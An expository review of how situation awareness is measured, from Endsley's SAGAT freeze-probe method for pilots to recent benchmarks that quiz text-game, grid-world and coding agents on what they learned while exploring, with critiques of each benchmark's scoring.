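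In 2021 Endsley published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research, that covered 243 studies.

| Measure | Share of expected differences detected |
|---|---|
| SAGAT, all 152 studies | 85.5% |
| SAGAT, the 64 studies that used it as intended | 94% |
| Real-time probes | 73% |
| SPAM | 64% |

Studies that used SAGAT as intended froze the scenario while it was running, had enough participants, and analyzed each level or question separately. Others asked everything at the end or added all the answers together. The 94% therefore describes SAGAT used as intended, and the 85.5% is nearer to what researchers have achieved with it in practice. Neither figure purely tests the measure, because when SAGAT shows no difference between two displays, it may have missed a real one, or the designers may have been wrong to expect the new display to help. Endsley found SAGAT and SPAM equally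 predictive.

Bakdash and colleagues (2021) took a much less favourable view of how well awareness predicts performance. They collected 678 correlations between the two from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26. Squaring it shows that about 7% of the variation in performance is associated with variation in awareness. Individual results varied widely, with a plausible range from −0.15, where more aware people perform slightly worse, to 0.60. The 0.66 that Salmon and colleagues found for their map-making students is above that range.

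The two analyses may disagree partly because they count evidence differently. Suppose a study compares performance with the answers to ten SAGAT questions, and only one correlation is statistically significant. A reviewer who looks for significant results can count the study as one where SAGAT predicted performance, whereas a reviewer who averages all ten correlations will record a small average. Bakdash and colleagues had already criticised Endsley's synthesis in 2020, warning that filtering results by significance can exaggerate how well a measure predicts performance.

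A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combines 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and describes the association with performance as moderate. The difference may be mostly in wording. By a common convention, a correlation of 0.3 is medium, so an average of 0.26 can be called either "moderate" or "weak".

*Measuring Situation Awareness* covers at least 477 primary studies and 38 measures, and recommends SAGAT as current best practice. It finds that self-ratings mostly fail to correlate with SAGAT or SPAM and seem to reflect confidence and workload. Confidence is still worth measuring, because an operator who wrongly feels well informed won't check. The recommendation of SAGAT doesn't independently confirm Endsley's findings. As the review acknowledges, its evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's own reviews, though those draw on more than 200 studies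 by many different researchers. Evidence on whether SAGAT gives consistent scores is limited. In one study of nursing students, a standard index of how closely scores on the different questions are related ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

### Memory, interruption and hints

With the screens blank, controllers have to remember what was on them. Critics object that a freeze tests memory and penalises people who sensibly rely on the display instead of memorising details. Endsley replies that pilots could still report the situation five or six minutes into a freeze, and that her meta-analysis found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind for a short time. So low scores probably don't come from forgetting during the pause or from poor memory in general.

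Whether a fact the controller could have looked up in a second should count as known depends on the job. A controller who is asked for an altitude only needs to know where to find it. But if two aircraft are converging and the controller doesn't realize they are at the same height, the altitudes on the screen won't help until something prompts the controller to look, and a SPAM question can itself be that prompt. Controllers can also put off a SPAM question until they are less busy, so their answers come disproportionately from calm moments.

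Another worry is that stopping people disrupts their work. Endsley tested this with six former military fighter pilots, who each flew 15 simulated missions against four enemy aircraft. In a third of the missions, she told them there would be no stop. In the rest, she told them there might be one, and she stopped half of these once, for two minutes. Neither the stop nor the expectation of one had a significant effect on how many enemy aircraft the pilots shot down (p = 0.86) or how often they were shot down themselves (p = 0.22). The p-value is the chance of seeing differences at least this large if stops had no effect.

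Six pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect. They were shot down slightly more often when they expected a stop that never came, and Endsley's analysis treated all 90 missions as independent although each pilot flew 15 of them. Later evidence that pauses do no harm is stronger. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that none of the 11 studies that looked for harm to performance or workload from SAGAT, which pauses the simulation, found any, while six of 15 did for SPAM, which leaves it running. SPAM may be worse because people have to answer questions while they work. Some participants have still complained that pauses are disruptive, and researchers cannot pause an aircraft in flight.

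Questions may change participants' awareness even when their performance stays the same. Nadine Sarter and David Woods argue that a question can act as a cue, bringing to mind something the participant would not otherwise have thought of or considered relevant. This effect, called reactivity, also concerns researchers who question AI agents. Endsley accepts that questions can steer attention, and much of her procedure is designed to limit this. If investigators asked only about fuel, pilots would watch the fuel gauge and could seem more aware of fuel while becoming less aware of everything else. Asking at random from the whole list makes it pointless to prepare for any one item. It also avoids revealing what matters at that moment, which questions chosen for their relevance would do.

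A randomly selected question can still remind a pilot of something. When investigators are also measuring performance, Endsley suggests running half of the trials without freezes as a check. Comparing the two halves would show whether the questions had changed what pilots did, but it could miss something a pilot learned from a question and had no occasion to use. *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes the matter as unresolved and calls for more research on whether SAGAT alters the awareness it measures.

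### Awareness and performance

A more basic objection is that awareness may add nothing to a description of how people perform. If investigators blame a crash on a loss of awareness, and their only evidence of the loss is the crash, they have explained nothing. Billings warns against this circular reasoning, and Sidney Dekker adds that investigators can use the phrase to accuse pilots in hindsight. Some definitions invite the problem. Uhlarik and Comerford cite one that equates situation awareness with expert-level performance, so a pilot could not be aware and still fly badly. They also point out that competent performance can occur without awareness, for example when an automated system is doing the work.

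Freeze questions measure awareness separately from performance, because investigators mark the answers against the state of the simulator, not how the flight ended. The two measures don't always agree. Endsley expects this, since people can make wrong decisions with perfect awareness and good ones with poor awareness. In sport, one review found that scores on SAGAT, a freeze-question method, did not significantly predict performance, perhaps because strength and speed matter so much.

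Bakdash and colleagues see the weak link as a reason to consider revising the major theories, which treat awareness as a critical cause of performance. They warn that improving people's awareness may not meaningfully improve their work. An average correlation of 0.26 can't settle this, because one would expect it if awareness were necessary but far from sufficient, and also if many of the questions concerned facts that made little difference to the task. The wide spread of results suggests that the link depends heavily on the job and on which facts investigators ask about. To find out whether better awareness improves performance, investigators would have to change what people know, for instance by altering a display, and see whether both their answers and their performance improve.

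Billings goes further and argues that situation awareness is an abstraction that nobody can measure. Sarter and Woods call it "just a label" for a variety of mental activities. But Billings accepts that investigators can assess what an operator knows about particular features of a situation, and SAGAT does only that when it is scored question by question. If pilots with a new display know the height of the ground in 30 freezes out of 50, and pilots with the old one know it in 40, the designers have a problem to fix whether or not situation awareness exists as a single thing.

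## Text-game agents quizzed on the world they moved through

Endsley relied on experts to write the questions for pilots and to answer the harder ones. In a text game, a program can do both, because designers build the game from a list of facts about where each object is, how the rooms connect and which doors are locked. Liu and colleagues use such lists in Task2Quiz, a method for measuring what an agent learns about a world by working in it. The agent first attempts a set of tasks, then takes a quiz about the rooms, doors and objects.

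### Choosing tasks that cover the map

Liu and colleagues choose tasks that together lead the agent through the whole map, because an agent that only fetches apples from the kitchen has no reason to learn about the attic. For every room the agent can reach and every object it can use, a program writes a candidate task and works out a sequence of actions that completes it. The task covers the rooms and objects involved in that sequence. The program repeatedly picks the task that covers the most of what remains uncovered, until nothing remains. Objects and interactions count for more than rooms.

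Suppose the house with the locked storeroom also has a bathroom with a cabinet. The program would first pick the task of bringing the box to the hall, because the agent has to pass through the corridor, kitchen and storeroom and use the drawer, the key and the door. It would then skip "Go to the kitchen", which adds nothing new, and pick "Open the bathroom cabinet", which adds the bathroom and the cabinet and completes the set.

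The benchmark has 30 environments: ten with 3–5 rooms, ten with 6–10 and ten with 16–20. The program locks 40% of the doors or containers while keeping the game solvable, and adds keys and other objects that are useless for the tasks. The benchmark has 224 tasks and 1,967 questions in total.

### An answer key that depends on the run

Fixed rules turn each fact into one or more questions. From the fact that the apple is in the kitchen, the program produces "Where is the apple?" and "Is the apple in the kitchen?" There are five types of question, illustrated here with examples from the storeroom house. The numbers in the last column are derived from the researchers' published percentages.

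| Type | Example | How an agent could find out | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Where is the box? | See it | 611 |
| Connectivity | Does the corridor lead to the storeroom? | Use the door between them | 422 |
| Direction | Which way is the kitchen from the hall? | Combine several moves | 405 |
| Matching | Which key fits the storeroom door? | Try the key | 170 |
| Property | Is the storeroom door locked? | Try the door | 359 |

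Each question has prerequisites, such as having opened a chest, and a program checks the record of the run to see whether the agent met them. If it did, the right answer is the fact itself. If it didn't, the question stays in the quiz and the right answer becomes "non-answerable", which the prompt tells the agent to reply when it lacks the information.

Take the question "Is the apple in the kitchen?" in a game where it is. One agent entered the kitchen during its tasks and another never did:

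| Reply | Agent that entered the kitchen | Agent that did not |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Right | Wrong |
| "No" | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Non-answerable" | Wrong | Right |

The environment understanding score is the share of all questions that the agent gets right:

Environment understanding score = right answers ÷ all questions

Suppose the quiz has 20 questions, and each agent answers 11 of the other 19 correctly and replies "yes" to this one. The first agent scores 12 ÷ 20 = 60% and the second scores 11 ÷ 20 = 55%. The second agent gets no credit for its true reply because it was a guess, and the score is meant to measure what the agent has learned.

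The prerequisites can cause a justified answer to be counted as wrong, because agents also learn from their instructions. For example, one task in the benchmark is to recover a key from the canteen floor. An agent that reads this has good reason to say the key is there, even if it never finds the canteen. If the prerequisite is a visit to the canteen, that answer counts as wrong.

Rules about sufficient evidence go back at least to *Interactive Language Learning by Question Answering* (Yuan, Côté and colleagues, 2019), which also used text games. The agent got a question before it explored, and in training it was rewarded for stopping once it had seen enough to answer. To learn whether an object was sharp, for example, it had to try cutting food with the object. An agent can only be sure that there is no egg in the house by looking everywhere, so when the right answer to a question about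 whether something existed was "no", the reward grew with the share of rooms and containers the agent had checked. The agents of the time struggled, while people answered everything correctly in five of the six settings. These agents knew what to look for as they explored, whereas agents in Task2Quiz see the questions only after they have finished their tasks.

### Better at the tasks, worse on the quiz

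Liu and colleagues tested four language models. These are their scores, in percent, without any added memory system:

| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz | Location | Connectivity | Direction | Matching | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.75 | 50.23 | 62.52 | 51.66 | 45.68 | 43.53 | 35.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.84 | 54.25 | 68.41 | 59.48 | 53.09 | 49.41 | 27.58 |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.16 | 52.41 | 62.85 | 56.40 | 53.33 | 38.24 | 35.65 |
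| Qwen3-32B | 34.38 | 58.55 | 63.38 | 69.87 | 58.90 | 44.30 | 43.65 |

GPT-5.1 completed twice as many tasks as Qwen3-32B but scored eight points lower on the quiz. All four models had their best or second-best scores on questions about location, which an agent can often learn from a single description. All four did poorly on hidden properties, such as whether a container is locked.

Larger maps also reduced task completion more than quiz scores. GLM-4.6 completed 100% of the tasks in the easy environments, 85% in the medium ones and 43% in the hard ones. Its quiz scores were 58%, 50% and 51%.

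The researchers then replaced the full history with memory systems, which store notes on past events and retrieve the relevant ones. They tested three such systems with each of the three models other than GPT-5.1. Success fell in all nine combinations, by 7 to 22 points. Quiz scores fell in seven and rose slightly in two. Liu and colleagues suggest that the notes leave out details from the full history, such as the layout of the rooms.

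### Testing the claim that doing differs from knowing

Liu and colleagues conclude that "doing is different from knowing" and that task success is a poor guide to what an agent understands. The reversal between GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B is their most striking evidence, but it could be an artifact of the answer key. An agent that stayed in its starting room and answered "non-answerable" to every question would complete almost no tasks and get a nearly perfect quiz score.

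Less extreme differences in exploration can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents take a quiz of 100 questions. Both get half of the questions right when they have seen the evidence, and both correctly say "non-answerable" three quarters of the time when they haven't. They differ only in how much they explored:

| | Explored widely | Explored little |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the evidence seen | 80 | 40 |
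| Right answers to those | 40 | 20 |
| Questions with the evidence not seen | 20 | 60 |
| Right answers to those | 15 | 45 |
| Quiz score | 55% | 65% |

The second agent knows half as many facts and scores ten points more.

There are signs that something similar happened in the experiment. Qwen3-32B barely beat GPT-5.1 on location and matching questions, and about four fifths of its lead came from connectivity and direction questions. In an appendix that separates the two kinds of right answer, Liu and colleagues report that agents often lacked the evidence to answer connectivity and direction questions, and that models could frequently get credit by replying "non-answerable". They also found that the mix of the two kinds varied substantially between models. The memory results fit as well. Qwen3-32B with a memory system called A-MEM had the highest quiz score in the experiment, 60.29%, but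 completed only 18.30% of its tasks, the joint lowest rate.

This doesn't prove that the key caused the reversal. An agent that fails may wander further than one that walks straight to its goal, so a low success rate doesn't show that Qwen3-32B saw less. A fair comparison would use only questions for which both agents had seen the evidence. The researchers may also have scored Qwen3-32B on a slightly different set of questions, because its percentages, unlike the other models', don't correspond to whole numbers of the 1,967 questions.

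The results by difficulty have the same weakness. An agent probably leaves more rooms unvisited on a larger map, and the extra "non-answerable" questions could keep its score from falling even though it knows less.

The easy environments support the conclusion better. GLM-4.6 completed every task there and still got 42% of the quiz wrong. Those tasks cover every reachable room and usable object, so an agent that completes them all will have come across most of what the quiz is about. The answer key also allows for what the agent hasn't seen, so each wrong answer was either a mistake about something GLM-4.6 had seen or a claim to know something it hadn't. Completing the tasks evidently didn't require the knowledge that the quiz tested. This is a narrower claim than the one the reversal suggests, that a model can be worse at the tasks and know more.

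### Whether exploration is the bottleneck

Liu and colleagues also conclude that reluctance to explore limits agents more than poor memory does. They point to the low scores on properties, which an agent can discover only by trying things, and argue that agents do no more than their tasks require. This is plausible, but the scores don't establish it. If an agent never tries a door, the right answer is "non-answerable", which it can give without exploring. Failing to explore therefore doesn't directly lower the score, and a low score means that the agent gave the wrong answer for what it had seen.

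According to the appendix, models did poorly on property questions both when they had seen the evidence and when they hadn't. Too little exploration can't explain the errors they made after seeing the evidence, for example when an agent had already tried the door.

The wording of the quiz might explain some of it. According to the prompt, the questions concern the game's initial state. Each task runs in a fresh copy of the environment, so that state is the same at the start of every task. An agent that unlocked a door and walked through it must therefore answer that the door is locked. If it reports the state it last saw, it gets the question wrong even though it followed events correctly.

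*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much exploration affects a model's answers, using simulated rooms that models see as images. In one condition, the model chose where to move and look, then answered questions such as what it would see from a given position. In the other, it received a ready-made record of an exploration and only had to answer. GPT-5.2 scored 46.0% with its own exploration and 57.1% with the ready-made record. Gemini 3 Pro scored 57.3% and 60.5%.

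GPT-5.2 scored about 11 points lower when it explored for itself, and Gemini 3 Pro about three points lower. Both models still got around 40% wrong when somebody else had done the exploring, so most of their errors in these rooms came from something other than their own exploration. Some came from misreading the images. Text-game agents don't have to read images, so the proportions may not apply to Task2Quiz. The same comparison would be easy to run there by giving each model the record of an agent that had visited every room and tried every lock.

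### What a quiz at the end misses

An agent in one of the larger Task2Quiz environments works through about a dozen tasks before the quiz. If it then gives the wrong location for a key, it may still have known the right one during the task that needed the key, so the wrong answer doesn't reliably explain a failure in that task.

Agents can lose knowledge during a game. Zhang and colleagues had models draw a map of the rooms at every step, and found that models could later make mistakes about parts of the map they had earlier gotten right.

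Because Task2Quiz asks about the initial state, it also leaves out much of what an agent needs to know while it works, such as where the key is now, whether the last command succeeded and what the agent is carrying. These facts change from one action to the next, and they are the closest equivalents to what Endsley asked her pilots.

### New tasks instead of questions

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests understanding without asking the agent to state any facts. In its protocol, WorldTest, the agent first explores an environment with no goal or reward. It can reset the environment as often as it likes, and it decides when to stop. It then gets a new task, often in an altered version of the environment. An agent that has worked out the rules should be able to do this task. The agent knows beforehand what kind of task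 is coming but not the details.

The researchers put this into practice in AutumnBench, which has 43 small worlds made of coloured cells on a grid. Some resemble arcade games, while others imitate plant growth or the building of sandcastles. Each world comes with three tasks, 129 in all:

- **Predicting hidden cells.** The agent watches a recorded sequence in which part of the grid is covered towards the end, and picks the right content for the covered part from six options.
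- **Detecting a change.** The agent acts in a world where one rule changes partway through, and has to identify the moment when the change first shows. It loses credit for being late and gets nothing for naming a moment well before the change.
- **Planning.** The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given pattern, without being able to reset.

Every agent faces the same three kinds of task in each world, however much it explored, and gets no credit for saying that it can't know. The answer key therefore doesn't vary between agents, as it does in Task2Quiz. It also means that an agent that explored badly can get the same low score as one that explored well but misunderstood what it saw.

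Warrier and colleagues report that humans scored 90.2%. The best of the five models in their main experiment, OpenAI's o3, scored 27.5%, and the others scored between 15.7% and 25.6%. Claude Opus 4.6, which they tested later, scored 39.9% overall, with 55.8% on planning, 44.2% on prediction and 19.8% on detecting changes. The improvement suggests that the earlier models' scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

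Twenty people from a pool of 517 attempted each problem. For the human figure, the researchers used the 80th percentile of their scores rather than the average, to allow for participants who made little effort. A planning problem that only five of the 20 solved would count as a full success for humans. The models had one attempt at each problem. On a subset of the problems, Claude 4 Sonnet scored anywhere from 6% to 26% depending on the wording of the prompt.

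Success in a new task doesn't prove understanding either. An agent choosing actions at random reached the planning goals 39.9% of the time when it had 1,000 steps, and every time in nine of the 43 worlds. A planning success in one of those nine worlds is therefore weak evidence of what an agent has learned. All five models in the main experiment scored below 39.9% on planning, though they may have taken fewer steps.

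An agent can fail a task even when it knows how the world works. The researchers also built an agent with direct access to the program behind each world, so that it could simulate the consequences of any action. It still did worse than the human benchmark on all three kinds of task. In planning, it searched only ten steps ahead, so it could fail to reach a more distant goal even though it had every rule available. The WorldTest score combines what an agent knows about a world with how well it can use that knowledge, two things that Task2Quiz tries to separate.

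AutumnBench provides better evidence about exploration, because the researchers could count how many of a world's rules took effect while the agent explored. People triggered 92.5% of the rules, and the five models triggered between 69.3% and 82.5%. Each model tended to score higher in worlds where it had triggered more rules, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.40. But models that had seen at least two thirds of the rules in action scored below 30%, so seeing a rule in action was far from enough to use it. The correlations might also arise because some worlds are easier both to explore and to understand.

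People and models also explored differently. People reset every world at least once, then often repeated their earlier actions with a small change, as an experimenter would. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds.

In one world, a blue cell moves on its own. Claude 4 Sonnet pressed the arrow keys, saw the cell move each time, and wrote in its notes that the keys controlled it, with left and right reversed. To check whether anything happened by itself, it tried a command meant for stepping through recordings, saw no effect, and noted that there was no automatic movement. Its notes have no record of it trying the command that lets a turn pass. When the recorded sequence in the test showed the cell moving without any key presses, the model started describing patterns in the movement but never revisited its conclusion about the keys. Its score for the task depends only on which of six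 pictures it picked. The researchers could see the mistaken belief because they had also given the model a place to write notes.

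## Coding agents asked to map a program every few steps

In *Theory of Code Space* (March 2026), Sapunov asks coding agents for a map of an unfamiliar program after every third action, rather than once at the end. Scoring each map shows how the agent's understanding changes over the run.

### Twenty actions in an unfamiliar program

Sapunov's software generates the programs, so it has a complete record of how their parts fit together. Each of the three test programs consists of 27 or 30 Python files that pass data through a series of processing stages. The stage files have names like mod_a.py that don't indicate their purpose, and some files are not involved in the processing.

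The agent may take 20 actions. It can list a folder, open a file, search for a word, or look up the short description of one function. A search returns only locations, so the agent has to open files to see what they contain, and 20 actions are too few to open them all.

In each map, the agent describes the files it knows about, their dependencies on one another, and the areas it hasn't explored. The programs have four kinds of dependency:

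| Kind | Meaning | How an agent can find it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import | One file loads another by name | Read the import statement | 67% |
| Call | Code in one file runs a function in another | Read the body of the code | 17% |
| Registry link | A settings file lists the stages to load | Read the settings and the loading code | 9% |
| Data flow | One file's output is another's input | Follow the code that runs the stages | 7% |

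The map must also include design rules, such as a ban on one file importing another directly or a requirement that data pass a validation step first. Sapunov plants 15 or 16 of these rules in each program, and every rule leaves some evidence, for example in a test file.

### Marking a map

A reported dependency is correct only if the first file, the second file and the kind all match the record exactly. Suppose a small program has five dependencies, and an agent reports four:

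| In the program | In the agent's map | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| cli.py imports runner.py | cli.py imports runner.py | Yes |
| cli.py imports config.py | cli.py imports config.py | Yes |
| cli.py calls runner.py | cli.py calls the function run_pipeline in runner.py | No, names a function |
| registry.py loads stages/mod_a.py | registry.py loads stages/ | No, names a folder |
| registry.py loads stages/mod_b.py | (nothing) | No |

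*Precision* is the share of reported dependencies that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the program's dependencies that the agent found. The F1 score combines them and is low if either is low:

Precision = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50

Recall = 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.44

The agent was right that cli.py calls runner.py, but it named both the function and the file. If the marking allowed this, the F1 score would rise to 0.67. Such differences also affect the real results. When Sapunov examined 40 dependencies that Gemini 2.5 Flash had wrongly reported, only two were made up. In 45% of cases, the model confused the kinds of dependency, often by listing a call as well as an import when the code did both. Another 22% involved files that the answer key didn't count as components.

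### Six models and three simple scripts

Sapunov compared six language models with three scripts that open files and extract what dependencies they can. One script starts with the settings files, one opens files at random, and one follows import statements from file to file. "Area" in this table means the area under the curve of F1 against actions, so earlier learning raises it.

| Agent | Dependency F1 | Precision | Recall | Area | Design-rule F1 |
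|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.676 | 0.782 | 0.597 | 0.306 | 0.739 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.664 | 0.983 | 0.502 | 0.350 | 0.778 |
| Script: settings first | 0.577 | 0.736 | 0.475 | 0.212 | 0 |
| Script: random | 0.538 | 1.000 | 0.368 | 0.142 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.470 | 0.642 | 0.373 | 0.259 | 0.517 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.321 | 0.764 | 0.212 | 0.140 | 0.423 |
| Script: follow imports | 0.293 | 1.000 | 0.173 | 0.079 | 0 |
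| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.242 | 1.000 | 0.138 | 0.205 | 0.376 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.147 | 0.897 | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.125 |

Each model ran once on each of the three programs, too few runs to rank GPT-5.3-Codex above Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT's scores differed by about 0.12 between its best and worst programs.

All four Gemini models scored below a script that opens files at random. The script copies every import from the files it opens, and imports make up two thirds of the answer key. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened 12 files and the script opened 13, but the model's final maps contained only 12% of the programs' imports, while the script's contained 55%. Everything the model reported was correct, so its low score was entirely due to what it left out.

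The models did better on dependencies that require some understanding of the code. Gemini 3.1 Pro found half of the data flows and GPT-5.3-Codex found 31%, while the scripts found none. Even so, no model found more than 18% of the calls.

Only the models found any design rules, and only after Sapunov rewrote the question to define each field of the answer and include worked examples. The scores in the table also depend on lenient marking, which ignores folder names, for instance. Under exact matching, they are close to zero. The new wording raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's dependency score from 0.328 to 0.469 but Claude's only from 0.639 to 0.664, so part of the original gap between them came from the instructions.

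The gap between models is much smaller in *RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with a different kind of question. It uses 500 questions that developers asked about 50 real codebases, which average about 1,200 files. The agent explores the code and answers once, in prose. A language model then marks the answer against a checklist of facts from the reply the developers accepted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 60.2% and Gemini 3 Flash 55.4%, while the best of the 20 models, GPT-5.2, scored 62.7%. On Sapunov's maps, Claude scored more than four times as high as Gemini 3 Flash. The two tests differ in many ways, and an older Claude model wrote the checklists and marked the answers. Still, Gemini 3 Flash probably understands code better than its maps suggest.

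Sapunov hasn't yet scored agents on an engineering task, so it is unknown whether an agent with a better map of one of these programs would also make better changes to it.

### Maps that got worse

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the largest area under the curve in the table, although GPT-5.3-Codex finished slightly ahead, because Claude's maps were better earlier in the run. Maps could also get worse during a run. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an F1 score of 0.33 after nine actions, then dropped 12 correct dependencies from one map to the next.

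Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same family, never lost a correct dependency. Gemini 3 Flash mapped only the three to five components it had examined most recently. Gemini 3.1 Pro steadily added to its map of one program but ended with an empty map of another.

An agent that drops dependencies from its map hasn't necessarily forgotten them. In the main experiment, the earlier maps stayed in the agent's context, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could have copied the 12 dependencies from its previous answer. Sapunov suggests that some models take each request as asking for a new summary instead of an update. An investigator could ask the agent directly about one of the missing dependencies. A correct answer would show that the agent can still report the dependency, even though it left it out of the map.

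The interval between questions determines what a curve can show. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) found that in spatial tasks, agents' beliefs began to drift from the truth an average of 2.42 steps before their actions broke down. In tasks with a fixed procedure, the actions more often failed first, because one wrong belief about a prerequisite can spoil an action while most other beliefs are still right. A map requested after every third action could easily come too late to warn of either kind of failure.

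### Exploring compared with being shown the files

Sapunov took the design from *Theory of Space* (February 2026), in which Zhang and colleagues found that models understood simulated rooms better from a ready-made record than from their own exploration. Sapunov tested whether this also holds for code, using two models and four conditions. The numbers are dependency F1 scores.

| What the agent gets | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
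|---|---|---|
| It explores for itself | 0.676 | 0.469 |
| A record of an earlier exploration | 0.665 | 0.561 |
| The best-connected files, one at a time | 0.737 | 0.641 |
| All files at once | 0.457 | 0.696 |

Gemini scored highest when it received all the files at once, and GPT scored lowest that way. Sapunov attributes GPT's result to overload from nearly 30 files at once, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT drew a map every three actions when it explored and only one map when it received everything. In a separate test where GPT explored and drew only a final map, it scored 0.538, which reduces exploration's advantage from 22 points to eight. GPT's scores on its best and worst programs differed by at least 0.25 in both one-map conditions, so the eight points could be chance. Gemini still did better with all the files when it drew only one map in each condition, scoring 0.696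 compared with 0.480 for exploring.

Both models did better when Sapunov's software chose well-connected files for them, which suggests that their own choices were imperfect. Gemini also gained nine points from reading a record of GPT's exploration. Sapunov attributes this gain to Gemini not having to decide what to do next, but GPT's record may simply have contained more useful files.

Theory of Space provides stronger evidence that models explore badly. The standard test has three rooms with four objects each, and one version describes everything in text, so agents can't fail by misreading images. GPT-5.2 answered 72.0% of the questions correctly after exploring for itself, and 83.9% after reading the record of a simple script that looks in every direction in each room before moving on. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 81.5% to 86.7%. The script needed about nine steps, while GPT averaged 11.4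 and Gemini 13.5. GPT tended to head for each new door as soon as it saw one, leaving the room half explored.

The spatial maps deteriorated too. At every step, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the new map placed each object the agent had already seen at least as accurately as the previous map had. In the text version, the placement was less accurate in about a third of these checks. The maps were still informative, because models with more accurate final maps tended to answer more questions correctly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.65.

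### Old beliefs after a change

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models revise their beliefs. After an agent had explored, they secretly moved or turned four objects, then had it explore again and report what had changed. With text, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro identified nearly all the changes. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 68.0% for moved objects and 14.3% for turned ones.

The researchers call a pull towards the old belief *belief inertia*. For a turned object, they count how often the agent still reports the old direction. For a moved object, they multiply two numbers:

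Inertia = cos θ × exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

Here θ is the angle between the agent's remaining error and the direction from the true position back to the old belief, *d* is how far the belief has moved, and σ is the agent's usual error in placing objects. Suppose σ is 1 and a chair that the agent had correctly placed at (0, 0) moves to (4, 0). If the agent now places it at (1, 0), the error points straight back to the old position, so cos θ is 1 and the inertia is 0.61. If the agent places it at (4, 1), the error is at a right angle to that direction, so cos θ is 0 and the inertia is zero.

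With images, GPT-5.2 still gave the old direction for 68.9% of turned objects and Gemini 3 Pro for 51.1%. With text, the figures were 5.5% and 7.9%. Both models were also poor at judging which way an object faced when they first saw it, so much of the problem with images may be that the models couldn't make out the new direction.

Sapunov has built a similar test for code but hasn't run it. The program would change partway through, and the score would be the share of affected dependencies and rules that the agent corrected in its map. In a control condition, the agent would see evidence of a change that never happened, to test whether it revises its map too readily. In *Do Code Agents Actually Understand the Code They're Working With?*, a blog post about the project, Sapunov also proposes adding documentation, which is often out of date in real codebases.

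### When a map becomes a set of notes

Questioning an agent during a task may change the behavior being measured, as it may with pilots in a paused simulator. An agent that writes a map may notice a gap in it, and it can consult the map later. Sapunov measured this reactivity by comparing runs that kept the maps in the context, runs that removed each map after the agent wrote it, and runs that asked for a map only at the end.

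| Treatment of the maps | GPT-5.3-Codex: dependencies | GPT-5.3-Codex: design rules | Gemini 2.5 Flash: dependencies | Gemini 2.5 Flash: design rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in context | 0.676 | 0.739 | 0.469 | 0.516 |
| Removed each time | 0.464 | 0.447 | 0.401 | 0.481 |
| Final map only | 0.538 | 0.570 | 0.480 | 0.273 |

Keeping the maps raised GPT's dependency score by 14 points compared with asking only at the end. It made no real difference to Gemini's dependency score but raised Gemini's design-rule score by 24 points. The main results come from runs that kept the maps, so they describe agents that were helped by being questioned, some more than others.

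The questions also affected where agents looked. In one program, after Sapunov gave the request for a map more structure, GPT opened four more of the stage files and its score rose from 0.392 to 0.636. Sapunov believes the new format exposed gaps in GPT's map.

Some designers have agents write such notes deliberately. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes several of these systems, including StateAct, in which the agent keeps a running account of the task's state, and ReflAct, in which it compares its current state with the goal before acting. Notes matter most when the information isn't recorded elsewhere. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports that an agent's score on an office task fell from 0.87 to 0.81 when its earlier reasoning was deleted partway through. When the agent had already saved its code to disk, deleting the reasoning didn't change the score. Sapunov's agents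 can read files but not write them, so the maps are the closest thing they have to saved notes.

Writing a map doesn't always help. When Zhang and colleagues asked their spatial models to draw a map before answering a question, the models did slightly worse than when they answered directly.

In Sapunov's test, both models scored lowest on dependencies when Sapunov removed the maps, even lower than with no intermediate questions. Sapunov suggests that writing the maps used up attention and context without leaving the agent anything to consult. But if the software removes the whole exchange, the agent continues from the same text as an agent that never had to answer. Either the software did not remove everything, or the seven- or eight-point difference is due to chance. If it is due to chance, GPT's 14-point gain from keeping the maps is also less certain than it looks.

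Researchers can isolate the effect of a question by holding the agent's actions fixed. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) asks an agent in a household text game for a step-by-step plan, which stays in its history. The paper then replays the same actions and observations without the question and the plan, and compares the activity inside the model's network before each action in the two versions. Because the actions are identical, any difference comes from the question and the plan.

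### Asking a copy of the agent

Forked probes are questions put to a copy of the run, so they don't change what the agent does in the original. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang and colleagues used these probes to ask agents whether each search result was useful. When the search tool was failing, the agents called 97 to 100% of its results useless.

The researchers also tested feeding the agent's answers back into the run. In one condition, the agent saw its latest judgment and a running count of useless results, and had to weigh continuing against answering. None of the three small models in this condition became more likely to stop as the count rose. But the success rate of one, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 19% to 36% because it stopped earlier regardless of the evidence. Notes can therefore improve an agent's results even when the agent doesn't use the information in them.

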